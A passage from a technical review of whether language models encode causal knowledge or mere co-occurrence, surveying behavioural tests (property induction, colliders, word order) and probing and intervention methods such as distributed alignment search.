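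A network trained on records of experiments can also learn a method that applies to new systems. Lampinen and colleagues extended their five-variable task to ten variables, of which only five mattered in any one case, and gave the network a cue about which five. The network learned from an expert that experimented only on those five, and then did the same for combinations it had never seen. In another task, two or more features always went together in the training data, so the network couldn't tell from the data alone which one mattered. Adding explanations in words allowed it to generalise correctly.

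### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have kept co-occurrence fixed, varied the causal graph and then compared the resulting geometries. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to build with invented words. One text could contain "dax causes wug" and "wug is caused by dax" equally often, and another "wug causes dax" and "dax is caused by wug" equally often. Each invented word would then come first in half the sentences of both texts. A table of which words share a sentence would be identical for both, and so would any vectors calculated from it.

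A language model trained on many such pairs could still distinguish the texts by their grammar. A difference between the two geometries would therefore count as evidence of causal knowledge only after the tests described earlier, on new word pairs and on interventions.

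## Tests of model answers: property inference and causal judgement

Most people who rely on a language model see only its answers. The developers of many of the strongest models don't release the hidden states, so researchers see little more. Researchers have therefore given models some tasks that psychologists designed for people, in which reasoning from kinds, scenes or causes can lead to different answers.

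### Extending an unnamed property

In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) tested property induction with a property deliberately left undefined. A typical task is to judge how well the premise that robins have "property P" supports the conclusion that sparrows, or all birds, have it too. In the first experiment, 110 people and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared pairs of such arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles. The 792 pairs covered eleven patterns that psychologists had described in 1990.

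GPT-4 agreed with people on the patterns that depend most directly on similarity and category membership. For example, it preferred the argument that sparrows share a property with robins and bluejays to the argument that geese do. GPT-3.5 often reacted to superficial features such as which argument came first. GPT-4 differed most clearly from people when extra evidence weakens an argument. If flies have a property, bees may well have it too. But if orangutans also have it, the property no longer looks specific to insects, and people tend to find the argument about bees weaker. GPT-4 preferred the longer argument on items of this type, and its explanation for this example treated the orangutans as further support.

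In a second experiment, people and models rated 1,168 single arguments. Han and colleagues compared the ratings with a formula from the 1990 research, which uses only similarities:

strength = α · (similarity of the conclusion to the nearest premise) + (1 − α) · (average similarity of everything in the domain to its nearest premise).

They set α to 0.5. For conclusions about one kind of animal or vehicle, GPT-4's ratings matched people's nearly as well as the formula did when it used people's similarity ratings. For arguments from one animal to all mammals, GPT-4's ratings did not correlate with people's.

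The formula has no causal term, but it can still make an inference stronger in one direction than in the other. Suppose the domain contains only mice, bats and squirrels, with a similarity of 0.4 between mice and bats, 0.8 between mice and squirrels, and 0.3 between bats and squirrels. The argument from mice to bats has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.8)/3 = 0.57. The argument from bats to mice has a strength of 0.48, because bats are less similar to the rest of the domain than mice are. Similarity alone can therefore make inferences asymmetric, as learned covariation can.

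### When the property should decide

An empty property gives no reason to prefer one relation over another. The more demanding test keeps the animals the same and changes the property, as in the experiments where people used a food web to reason about diseases and family relations to reason about genes. Han and colleagues tried a few items of this kind on GPT-4. The table shows which premise people found more convincing in earlier research and which GPT-4 preferred.

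| Conclusion | Property | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks | Livers with two chambers | Chickens, not tigers | Chickens |
| Hawks | Gathering large amounts of food at once | Tigers, not chickens | Chickens |
| Mosquitoes | Cells that need carbon dioxide | Ladybugs, not vampire bats | Ladybugs |
| Mosquitoes | Travelling at a certain speed after eating | Vampire bats, not ladybugs | Ladybugs |

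Tigers and hawks both hunt, which could give them similar feeding habits, and vampire bats and mosquitoes both fly off after feeding on blood. GPT-4 followed the taxonomy every time. It also followed overall similarity on two other items where the property should have mattered more than similarity. One compared poodles and Dobermanns as evidence that German shepherds can bite through wire. Poodles are the better evidence, because if even a poodle can do it, a German shepherd probably can.

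GPT-4 used food links when the property was unspecified. It judged that a property of bananas was more likely than a property of mice to extend to monkeys, and that a property of carrots was more likely to extend to rabbits than the reverse. Its explanation for the second judgement was that animals can acquire properties from what they eat.

Han and colleagues asked each question only once and describe such examples as little more than anecdotal. The explanations also show that a model can choose the right answer for a bad reason. GPT-3.5 chose the vampire bats, as people do, but its explanation was that vampire bats are closely related to mosquitoes.

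GPT-4 is an old model, and nobody appears to have published results for its successors on the full test, which uses both diseases and genes for the same species. The more recent experiment by Sobotka and colleagues can't replace this test, because its invented properties had no meaning that could make one relation more relevant than another.

### Triads given to models

In triad tasks, models have sometimes matched items of the same kind and sometimes items from the same scene. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) compares people's choices with choices derived from models' internal vectors and with the models' answers. In some examples where people and models disagreed, people matched *cat* with *meow* and *dryer* with *lint*, while the models matched *cat* with *rat* and *dryer* with *dishwasher*. The paper suggests that people sometimes rely on association where models rely on type, but describes the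 examples as too few for a firm conclusion. The examples also come from lists of the strongest agreements and disagreements, so they may not be typical.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, found the opposite preference. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to pick the two most closely related items from sets such as *seagull*, *sky* and *dog*. Pairing the seagull with the sky is a relational choice, and pairing it with the dog is a categorical one. The score is the number of relational choices minus the number of categorical ones, averaged over 100 runs for each model and language.

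| Model | English prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.30 | 8.90 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 6.78 | 5.30 |

Both models made more relational choices in both languages. Chinese prompts raised the relational score for GPT-4o and lowered it for ERNIE, and the average over the two models hardly changed. Earlier studies had found that East Asians prefer relational pairs more than Americans do, which might lead one to expect higher scores in Chinese. A hundred runs on the same items show how much a model's answers vary by chance, but not whether the result would hold for other items.

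The wording may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. A seagull and the sky are closely *related* but not at all *similar*, so asking for related items encourages relational choices. Materials had a similar effect on people, who sorted the same kinds of picture by scene or by category depending on the other pictures in the set. Neither study separates cause and effect (*cat* and *meow*) from other relations, such as that between an animal and a place (*seagull* and *sky*).

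### Two causes of one effect

A more direct test of causal judgement uses a collider, a causal graph in which two independent causes have the same effect. Suppose dry soil and root disease can each make a plant wilt. When we learn that a plant has wilted, both causes become more likely. If we then learn that its soil is dry, root disease becomes less likely again, because the dry soil accounts for the wilting. This drop in probability is called explaining away.

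To put numbers on the example, suppose that half of all plants have dry soil and half have root disease, independently of each other. Each cause makes a plant wilt with probability m = 0.8, and other causes do so with probability b = 0.1. With n of the two causes present, the chance of wilting is

1 − (1 − b)(1 − m)ⁿ,

which is 0.10 for neither cause, 0.82 for one and 0.96 for both. The chance of root disease is then:

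| What we know | Chance of root disease |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| The soil is dry | 0.50 |
| The plant has wilted | 0.66 |
| The plant has wilted and the soil is dry | 0.54 |
| The plant has wilted and the soil is not dry | 0.89 |

Someone who knew only that dry soil, root disease and wilting go together would expect dry soil to make root disease more likely in every case. Text could encourage this mistake, because a gardening guide that lists the causes of wilting puts *dry soil* and *root disease* side by side. The words can therefore co-occur often even if the conditions are independent in real gardens.

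In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave four language models a collider task, in which two causes share one effect. In an earlier study, 48 students had done the same task. The cover stories came from economics, sociology and meteorology. In one, living in cities and having little interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. The students and the language models rated from 0 to 100 how likely one variable was, given what they knew about the others. The last column of the table shows how well a causal model of the collider with four adjustable parameters fitted the ratings.

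| | Effect unknown: one cause makes the other | Effect present: one cause makes the other | Correlation with causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pattern | No more or less likely | Less likely | |
| People | More likely | Slightly less likely | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | Slightly less likely | Much less likely | 0.88 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Almost no different | Less likely | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | More likely | More likely | 0.73 |
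| Gemini Pro | More likely | More likely | 0.67 |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro violated the independence of the causes more severely than people did, and they failed to explain away. We would expect both errors from association. All four models still rated the effect higher when more of its causes were present, so this easier question could not have revealed the errors.

The models also relied more on prior knowledge of the topics than people did. When Dettki and colleagues estimated the strength of each cause from the ratings, the average difference between the two strengths was 0.12 for people and at least 0.45 for every model. Such knowledge can make it reasonable to treat the causes as dependent. A reader who believes that city dwellers are less religious has a reason to link those two causes, regardless of how the story describes mobility. In some versions, the researchers reversed the direction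 of the variables, for instance by making city life cause *low* mobility, which should reduce the influence of real-world knowledge on the averages.

### Newer models and meaningless names

*Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) extended the test to more than 20 models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Models showed explaining away in 27 of 30 cases, but in eight they still violated the independence of the causes when they had to answer immediately with a single number. The reasoning model o3 showed explaining away and treated the causes as independent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, did neither.

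Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, replaced the variable names with random strings such as *u8jzPde0Ig*. A model can't have learned from its training text that two such strings go together, yet most models explained away more strongly than people and treated the causes as independent. Their answers must have come from the causal statements in the prompt and a general ability to use them. Adding irrelevant sentences weakened explaining away in many models, but instructing them to think step by step largely restored it.

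The correct amount of explaining away depends on how often each cause, and any unmentioned cause, produces the effect, so stronger explaining away isn't always better reasoning. When the effect was present, people rated a cause only about 0.1 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, if the other cause was present than if it was absent. In the example of the wilted plant, the same difference is 0.89 − 0.54 = 0.35. But if each cause produces wilting only half the time, and unmentioned causes also produce it half the time, the correct difference is 0.06. Someone who expects many unmentioned causes should therefore explain away only weakly. Whatever these numbers are, the two causes remain independent while the effect is unknown, so judging them to be dependent is a clearer sign of associative thinking.

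By these estimates, most models treated the stated causes as stronger than people did and allowed for fewer unmentioned ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the stated causes as almost certain to produce the effect and as almost the only causes. That suits a puzzle in which the prompt lists everything relevant, but it could be dangerous in medicine. If a patient has a fever but not flu, and the prompt mentions only flu and malaria, a model that ignores other causes will conclude that the patient almost certainly has malaria. The prompts didn't tell models whether to consider unmentioned causes, so the ratings don't show whether the models could have allowed for them if asked.

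### Familiar stories with a missing cause

Colliders test whether a model can use unfamiliar causal links. *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference* (Hong, Ryzhova and colleagues, 2023) tests familiar ones, using 21 stories about everyday activities. In one, a woman bakes a cake and adds star-shaped sprinkles. Depending on the version, an earlier passage states that she got cake decorations, states that there were none, or doesn't mention them. Cakes and sprinkles go together in all three versions, but stating that there were no decorations removes the cause of the sprinkles.

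The 251 people in the study read the passage about the sprinkles more slowly when the story had ruled them out. They read it as fast when the story left out the decorations as when it included them, presumably because they assumed that she had some. For the models, Hong and colleagues measured surprisal, −log P(word | story so far), which is higher for less expected words. Surprisal was higher for GPT-3 and Vicuna, an open model, when the story had ruled the sprinkles out than when it had included the decorations. But none of the more than 30 models had lower surprisal when the story left out the decorations than when it ruled them out. In the cake story, GPT-3's average surprisal was 20.3 when the story included decorations, 27.9 when it left them out and 28.0 when it ruled them out.

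Two opposing effects may have cancelled out. Saying there were no decorations rules out sprinkles, but it also brings up the topic of decorations, which makes the word *sprinkles* more predictable. Surprisal reflects both effects, so it doesn't measure only whether a model understood the contradiction. The models tested are also far weaker than current ones.

### Word order and wording

A model that bases its causal judgements on causes should give the same judgement for "the flood closed the road" and "the road closed because of the flood". Joshi and colleagues showed that a model can learn the order of mention in its training text and mistake it for causal direction. Order also matters within the prompt. In *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected causal statements from general, medical and scientific texts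 and rewrote each one in two versions, one with the cause first and one with the effect first. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1.

The models generally did better with explicit wording, such as "because" or "due to", than with wording such as "promote" or "contribute to". Some did much worse when the text mentioned the effect before the cause, especially without an explicit causal word. GPT-4o was biased towards finding a causal relation, and Falcon-40B was biased towards finding none.

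The models also missed more real causal links and reported more false ones when the researchers inserted up to 150 words or ten other items between a cause and its effect. The false links often involved something mentioned close by. For example, a text might begin with a heavy snowfall, go on to road clearing, rerouted buses and careful pedestrians, and end with a traffic jam. Wu and colleagues warn that a model may identify the pedestrians, mentioned just before the traffic jam, as the cause and miss the snow.

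They trace these failures to the way models predict text. A model estimates the probability of each word given all the earlier ones, whereas a causal graph gives the probability of each event given only its direct causes. In "it rained, so the ground is wet, so people walk carefully", the model uses the rain to predict that people walk carefully, although the rain adds nothing once we know that the ground is wet. This argument is weaker than the experiments. Word-by-word prediction can represent any probability distribution, and a good enough predictor would learn to give the rain no extra weight. A model that predicts word by word can also still use a causal graph that the text describes.

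### Causal graphs in medicine and biology

Wu and colleagues also asked models to reconstruct whole causal graphs from specialist fields, with and without a sample of data. The table gives GPT-4o's results on five networks. A correction means adding, removing or reversing one link, and the number of pairs is the number of possible links, ignoring direction.

| Network | Variables | Pairs | Corrections without data | Corrections with data |
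|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 28 | 18 | 22 |
| Sachs (proteins in cells) | 11 | 55 | 29 | 53 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 37 | 666 | 406 | 232 |
| Hepar II (liver disease) | 70 | 2,415 | 1,172 | 1,275 |

Without data, about half or more of the pairs needed correcting. In the larger networks, where only a small share of the pairs have a direct link, a graph with no links would have been more accurate. Adding data clearly helped in only one of the five cases. In a separate test with artificial data, models did worse when the numbers had more digits, which suggests that they had trouble even reading the data. A model that can run statistical software doesn't have to read the numbers this way, so the results are little evidence of what it could achieve.

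If a model marked things as causally connected because they belong to the same subject, it would produce many wrong links, but the scores alone can't confirm that this is what happens. Wu and colleagues conclude that language models should not decide whether a causal link exists or which way it runs. They used a model to suggest where to search, then chose the best graph using a statistical score based on the data. On medium and large networks, the models' suggestions narrowed the search better than two standard statistical methods. Knowing which things are related can therefore help in a search for causal links, even when it is a poor guide to which thing causes which.

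Other evidence on specialist subjects is less direct. In the 2026 collider experiments, each model's results were similar across economics, sociology and weather. Claude 3 Opus correctly answered fewer than 70% of the news questions with misleading causes from Chi and colleagues. Stronger models have since replaced the ones in these studies, so the error rates are out of date, but the tests still show which kinds of mistake to look for.

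### What correct answers reveal about geometry

A correct causal answer is weak evidence on its own about the geometry inside a model. In Dettki's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's correlation with people's ratings rose from about 0.34 to 0.85 when it reasoned step by step before answering. The model's weights, including every embedding and unembedding, were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the extra text it wrote and the hidden states it computed along the way. A model that shows explaining away when the variables are named with random strings can't be getting the answer from a stored geometry of those variables, because it has none.

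Answers and vectors can give different results even for similarity. Han and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of animals or vehicles were. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at more than 0.6, and GPT-3.5's at more than 0.4. Cosines between vectors from a related OpenAI model matched people's ratings less well. The vectors came from a different model, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows the risk of inferring a model's answers from its vectors, or the reverse.

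Wrong answers are equally hard to interpret. A model may have the relevant information in its hidden states but fail to use it, which only probes and interventions can detect. Most of these tasks also have no single correct numerical answer. Dettki and colleagues did not specify how strong the causes were, whereas the CLADDER benchmark supplies every probability needed to calculate the answer.

### Testing a model before relying on it

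A specialist can do without knowing the geometry if the model's answers hold up where association and causation conflict. That requires choosing questions for both properties. For lung cancer, a small set might look like this:

| | Causes lung cancer | Does not cause lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Often mentioned with it | Smoking | A persistent cough |
| Seldom mentioned with it | Beryllium dust | Wearing a hat |

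A model that relied entirely on association would be right about smoking and the hat but wrong about the cough and the beryllium. If most questions resemble the first two, it will have a high overall score, so the specialist should score the four groups separately. The cough question also tests causal direction, since a cough is a symptom of the disease.

How models generalize between similar causes needs a separate test. Joshi and colleagues ask whether a model that has read that smoking causes cancer would infer something about vaping, because the two words occur in similar contexts. The same reasoning could mislead the model about nicotine patches, which also appear in texts about smoking but involve no smoke. A useful test would therefore include both things that share smoking's harmful component and things that share only its context.

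Each question should appear in several forms, with the cause first or last, with or without an explicit causal word, and with or without unrelated details between the cause and the effect. If the judgement changes, the model is responding to the wording. Some questions should ask what would happen after an intervention, such as suppressing the cough with medicine. Others should rule out every cause mentioned in the prompt, to test whether the model allows for other causes.

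The prompt must not give away the answer. Wu and colleagues found that including the true causal relations in the background information could make a method look better than it was. Recent findings that overturned an accepted view are especially useful as test material, because most of the older text supports the wrong answer. The specialist should test the same model that will be used, with the same instructions and software, because a request to think step by step completely changed some models' answers.

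## Probes and interventions on hidden states

When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can study more than its answers by using probes to read information from its hidden states and interventions to alter those states.

### What a successful probe shows

If a probe correctly predicts which is the cause from the hidden state after a sentence about smoking and cancer, that state must contain something that varies with the right answer, but the model may never use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrates this with artificial data in which one property of the text varied at random and was irrelevant to the network's task. A probe still recovered the property from the network's vectors well above chance. Networks with smaller vectors retained less of it and did the task just as well.

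A probe can also learn the labels by itself. If it often sees *walk* labelled as a verb, it can memorise that link without any information about grammar, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains. The usual check is a control task, which *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced. Researchers give every word a random label, keep that label wherever the word appears, and train a second probe to predict it. Because the labels mean nothing, the second probe can succeed only by memorising them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

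selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels.

If selectivity is low, the probe's success may be due to its capacity to memorise. The control score depends heavily on how many test words the probe has already seen. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a look-up table could do the control task by repeating the label of every known word and guessing the most common label for new ones. If one test word in ten is new and the most common label covers 20% of words, the table scores 1 − (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.92. If every test word is new, the table can only guess, so selectivity can be high even for a probe that relies on another shortcut, such as the wording of the sentences.

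Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained probes to identify how two words are related, for instance as opposites or as a kind and its subkind. They tested the probes on new words and also checked direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best probe recognised opposites 98% of the time, although the cosines between words hardly distinguished opposites from synonyms. They then reversed the order of the words, which also changed the correct label for pairs such as *animal* and *dog*. Accuracy fell from 88% to 81% for pairs labelled as going from subkind to kind, and from 89% to 65% for pairs labelled as going from kind to subkind, so the probe had learned direction only partly. A probe for causes needs the same test, since it could otherwise score well by detecting that two things are related without identifying which is the cause.

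### Erasing and swapping

To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers can erase it. If v is a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction that a probe relies on, they replace each hidden state h with

h′ = h − (h · v)v,

which has no component along v. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) measures how much this kind of removal affects the model's main task. A loss of accuracy shows that the model relied on something along v, provided that erasing a random direction does less damage. It doesn't identify what that something was, because one direction can carry several kinds of information.

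Researchers can also replace all or part of a hidden state with one from another prompt and check whether the output changes to match. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) studies prompts that state, for example, that the time from January to March equals the time from May to some other month. The model has to work out the interval and add it to May. In the middle layers, the part of the hidden state that depends jointly on the first two months was arranged by the interval between them, and interventions showed that it affected the prediction. In later layers, the part that depends on all three months was arranged by the answer, and interventions showed that it also affected the prediction. Co-occurrence can produce the circle of months, but a model can do arithmetic with months, so a geometry's origin doesn't determine whether the model uses it.

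### Inferring properties from a category to its members

*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) used interventions to separate taxonomy from similarity. If all birds have some property, then robins and penguins both have it. But the psychologist Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins. They seem to judge partly by how similar an animal is to a typical bird.

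Rodriguez and colleagues asked four models questions such as whether robins are *daxable*, given that birds are. The models couldn't recall the answer, because the property is invented. The questions covered 44 categories and 1,281 kinds of object. Each category appeared with its members and with an equal number of non-members, half of them very similar to the category and half very dissimilar. This design matters because members usually are more similar to their category, so an ordinary sample would not separate the two explanations. These are some of the similarities to *bird*:

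| | More similar | Less similar |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | eagle (0.95) | penguin (0.82) |
| Other things | bee (0.92) | cabinet (0.08) |

These numbers come from SPoSE, a set of vectors fitted to people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. The researchers made a second set of pairs using text-derived vectors, which have a separate entry for each sense of a word, such as *bat* the animal and *bat* the sports equipment. Each set contained 4,032 pairs. The table shows how often the models followed the taxonomy (chance is 0.50) and how strongly their preference for "Yes" correlated with similarity.

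| Model | Followed taxonomy, text pairs | Followed taxonomy, SPoSE pairs | Correlation, text vectors | Correlation, SPoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.65 |

The models could do the basic task. When the premise and the question mentioned different invented properties, they preferred "No" in 83% to 98% of cases.

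The correlations with SPoSE overstate the influence of similarity. SPoSE has no vectors for whole categories, so the researchers represented *bird* by the average of its members, which puts birds close to *bird* by construction. Part of the correlation therefore reflects category membership. Comparing members only with other members, and non-members only with other non-members, avoids this problem, and even then the models were more inclined to say "Yes" to the more similar items. On average, they still tended to accept dissimilar members and reject similar non-members, although Llama often accepted similar non-members in the SPoSE set.

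### Distributed alignment search

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the hidden state that determines these answers. They used distributed alignment search, a method that starts from a hypothesis about the steps a model takes. Here, the hypothesis was that the model works out whether the second thing is a kind of the first, and answers accordingly. If some part of the hidden state holds the result of that step, transplanting it from another prompt should change the answer in a predictable way:

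1. Choose two prompts, such as a *base* about birds and cabinets, where the answer is "No", and a *source* about birds and robins, where it is "Yes".
2. Run the model on both and record the hidden states at the same layer and position.
3. Rotate both hidden states, which means describing the same vectors with a new set of axes.
4. Replace some of the base's new coordinates with the source's, leave the rest alone, and rotate back.
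5. Let the model finish processing the base prompt, and check whether its answer has changed to "Yes".

Training adjusts the rotation so that as many swaps as possible have the predicted result. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that succeed on new pairs of prompts.

The rotation is necessary because a model may spread one piece of information over many numbers. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and their difference determines whether the second thing is a kind of the first. Let the base be (3, 1), with a sum of 4 and a difference of 2, and the source be (1, 5), with a sum of 6 and a difference of −4. Swapping either number alone would mix the sum with the difference. If we instead keep the base's sum of 4 and take the source's difference of −4, we get (0, 4). In general, if R is the rotation and P is a matrix that keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the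 others to zero, the new hidden state is

h′ = Rᵀ(P R h_source + (I − P) R h_base).

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the same three operations of rotating, swapping and rotating back.

The search must stay this simple for its results to mean anything. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers may use any reversible transformation instead of a rotation, they can match almost any network to almost any algorithm. One experiment tested language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, on completing sentences like "Anna and Tom were at the park, and Tom threw the ball to", where the answer is *Anna*. With a flexible enough transformation, the swaps worked 100% of the time. The transformation can in effect do the computation that researchers then attribute to the model.

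Rodriguez and colleagues used only rotations and added a control in which the search had to make the model prefer the irrelevant words *chart* and *view* to "Yes" and "No". The search always did worse on this task, so it was not simply imposing an arbitrary response. Swaps worked best around the last token of the second noun, at about layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B.

### Why taxonomy and similarity seem entangled

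If the search found a part of the hidden state that holds only taxonomy, that part should work equally well for robins, penguins and bees. Rodriguez and colleagues trained the search on a balanced set of pairs, then tested it on another balanced set and on a set of only difficult cases (dissimilar members and similar non-members).

| Model | Text pairs, balanced | Text pairs, difficult | SPoSE pairs, balanced | SPoSE pairs, difficult |
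|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

With the SPoSE pairs, accuracy fell from 0.80–0.85 to 0.63–0.67. In another experiment, the training pairs included only similar members and dissimilar non-members, so either taxonomy or similarity was enough to tell them apart. The result again transferred poorly to the difficult cases. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are entangled, because even a search trained to isolate taxonomy found a part of the hidden state that was also sensitive to similarity.

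The lower scores may have a narrower explanation, because the models themselves make more mistakes on difficult cases. If a model wrongly judges that bees share the property of birds, a perfect transplant of that judgement will produce the wrong answer and count as a failed swap. Similarity may therefore have already influenced the judgement by this point, while earlier layers could still hold taxonomy and similarity separately. The extent of the entanglement also depends on the measure, since the drop was only 0.03 to 0.05 for the text pairs.

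Neither taxonomy nor similarity is a causal relation, and nothing about *daxable* would prompt a model to use causal information. But the method would also work for causes if researchers replaced the step "is a kind of" with "is a cause of" and used causal pairs and merely associated pairs as the difficult cases.

### Causal questions that contradict common sense

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) applies probes and interventions to causal questions from CLADDER, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short stories that contain causal evidence. Some stories agree with common sense, some contradict it (for example, smoking prevents lung cancer), and some use made-up words.

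Ding and Zhang trained a linear probe on commonsense stories and tested it on stories that contradicted common sense. Across nine models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy was at least 96.9%. The models' answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time. Ding and Zhang conclude that the hidden states encode the causal direction the story supports, while the answers revert to common sense.

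The answers don't fit the second half of that conclusion. A model that always followed common sense would get nearly all of these questions wrong, rather than half. Qwen2.5-7B was also right only 54% of the time on the *commonsense* stories. Several models, including DeepSeek 7B, answered "Yes" to almost everything, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model mostly answered "No". A general preference for one answer explains a score near 50% better than a return to common sense does.

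Ding and Zhang made three interventions at the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. In the first, they paired each question with its reverse ("Does A cause B?" and "Does B cause A?"), found the main direction in which the hidden states of such pairs differ, and erased it. Over 30 pairs, this removed 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for the two questions. Erasing a random direction had almost no effect.

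This result is less impressive than it looks. The direction comes from the differences between paired questions, so removing it makes their hidden states more alike, and at the last layer the model computes its output directly from those states. A separate method that erases everything a linear probe could use to predict the label removed only 22% of the difference between the two predictions. Most of that difference therefore probably came from something other than the information the probe relied on.

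The second intervention pushed hidden states along the same direction. Accuracy on the 80 questions stayed between 0.49 and 0.51, compared with 0.50 before. With so few questions, the test couldn't reliably detect a change smaller than about ten percentage points. Most of the pushes were also small, because the average position of the commonsense questions was only about half a standard deviation from that of the others.

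Finally, they took 42 questions the model had answered wrongly and replaced the whole hidden state at the last token with one from a commonsense question it had answered correctly. This corrected 24 of the 42 answers (57%). States from random other questions corrected 13, and adding only the average difference between the two groups corrected 8.

After the last layer, however, the model can no longer combine this hidden state with the story, so replacing it gives the model the other question's answer. If that answer was "Yes" and the right answer here was also "Yes", the swap counts as a correction. With two possible answers, we would expect this about half the time, which is within the 95% confidence interval for the 57% (43% to 71%). The swap confirms that the last hidden state determines the answer, which is true of any model of this type, but gives almost no evidence about causal knowledge.

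### Causal direction or the answer in the prompt?

The probe could have reached its high accuracy without any information about causes. Its training set contained 80 questions in their original form and the same 80 reversed, and Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's label is partly confounded with the format of the question. If a story mentions smoking before cancer, the original question mentions them in the same order and the reversed question in the opposite order. A probe that detected only whether the question's order matches the story's could therefore succeed on every kind of story.

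The probe and the models seem to have been tested on different sets of questions, so the 0.97 and the 0.5 do not measure exactly the same thing. An accuracy of 0.994 corresponds to 159 out of 160, which suggests that the probe's score includes the reversed questions, whereas the models' scores are multiples of 1/80.

The random-label control is inconclusive. Selectivity was at least 0.30 for every model, but each question and its reverse had the same random label, so the control could not reveal a probe that relied on the order of the question. Only 13 of the 31 cause-and-effect pairs appeared in both training and testing. A look-up table would be right on those 13 and at chance on the rest, for an expected score of about 0.42 + (0.58 × 0.5) = 0.71 if all the pairs were equally common. The control probes averaged 0.64 to 0.69, so a large gap between them and the real probe was almost guaranteed.

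Ding and Zhang's more careful test used six families of invented problems, which stated a direct causal link, a common cause, or only a correlation. Two families had the same observed frequencies and differed only in what happened after an intervention, so co-occurrence couldn't tell them apart. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe and the model's own answers were both right every time, even when misleading causal words contradicted the evidence, so the gap between them had disappeared.

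When Ding and Zhang left both of these matched families out of the probe's training, the probe's accuracy on the family with a direct link fell to 0.083, while the model still answered every question correctly. The model had used the information about interventions, but what the probe had learned didn't carry over to a new type of problem. Probes also transferred poorly between wordings, scoring at least 0.95 when trained and tested on the same wording but averaging 0.672 when tested on a different one.

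Other results show that the probe wasn't just memorising specific words. A probe trained on CLADDER scored 0.84 to 0.91 at layer 24 on COUNTERBENCH, a benchmark with made-up names. It scored only 0.51 to 0.61 at layer 16, and Ding and Zhang selected layer 24 after seeing the results.

Qwen2.5-7B also did much better when asked to choose between two arrows, such as "smoking → cancer" and "cancer → smoking", and got nearly every item right. But a story in which smoking prevents cancer reverses the effect of smoking while keeping the arrow in the same direction as in the real world, so a model could choose the right arrow from ordinary knowledge.

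The results support the modest claim that the hidden states contain information about how the question relates to the story, and sometimes about the answer the story supports. This differs from stored knowledge of what causes what, because the story supplied the relation. Models can hold such stated relations in a very simple form. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) used prompts that stated several attributes of several entities. Two directions in the hidden states recorded which entity and which relation the question was about, like the row and column of a table. Moving a hidden state from one cell to another changed the attribute the model named. A model could look up "smoking prevents cancer" in the same way as "Alice owns a bicycle". Testing for stored causal knowledge therefore requires prompts that don't contain the answer.

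### Vectors that drive a task and vectors that represent a concept

A direction that represents causation well may not be the one that produces causal answers. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared two ways of finding the attention heads responsible for a concept. It used seven concepts, including cause and effect (*rain* → *wet*), category (*apple* → *fruit*) and opposites (*hot* → *cold*). Each prompt gave a few examples of a concept and asked the model to continue the pattern. The prompts came in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice.

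The researchers first looked for heads that drive the answer. They scrambled the examples so that they no longer showed a pattern, then restored the normal output of one head at a time and measured how much the right answer recovered. The sum of the most effective heads' outputs is a *function vector*. The researchers then used RSA to look for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a concept, whatever their format. The sum of those heads' outputs is a *concept vector*.

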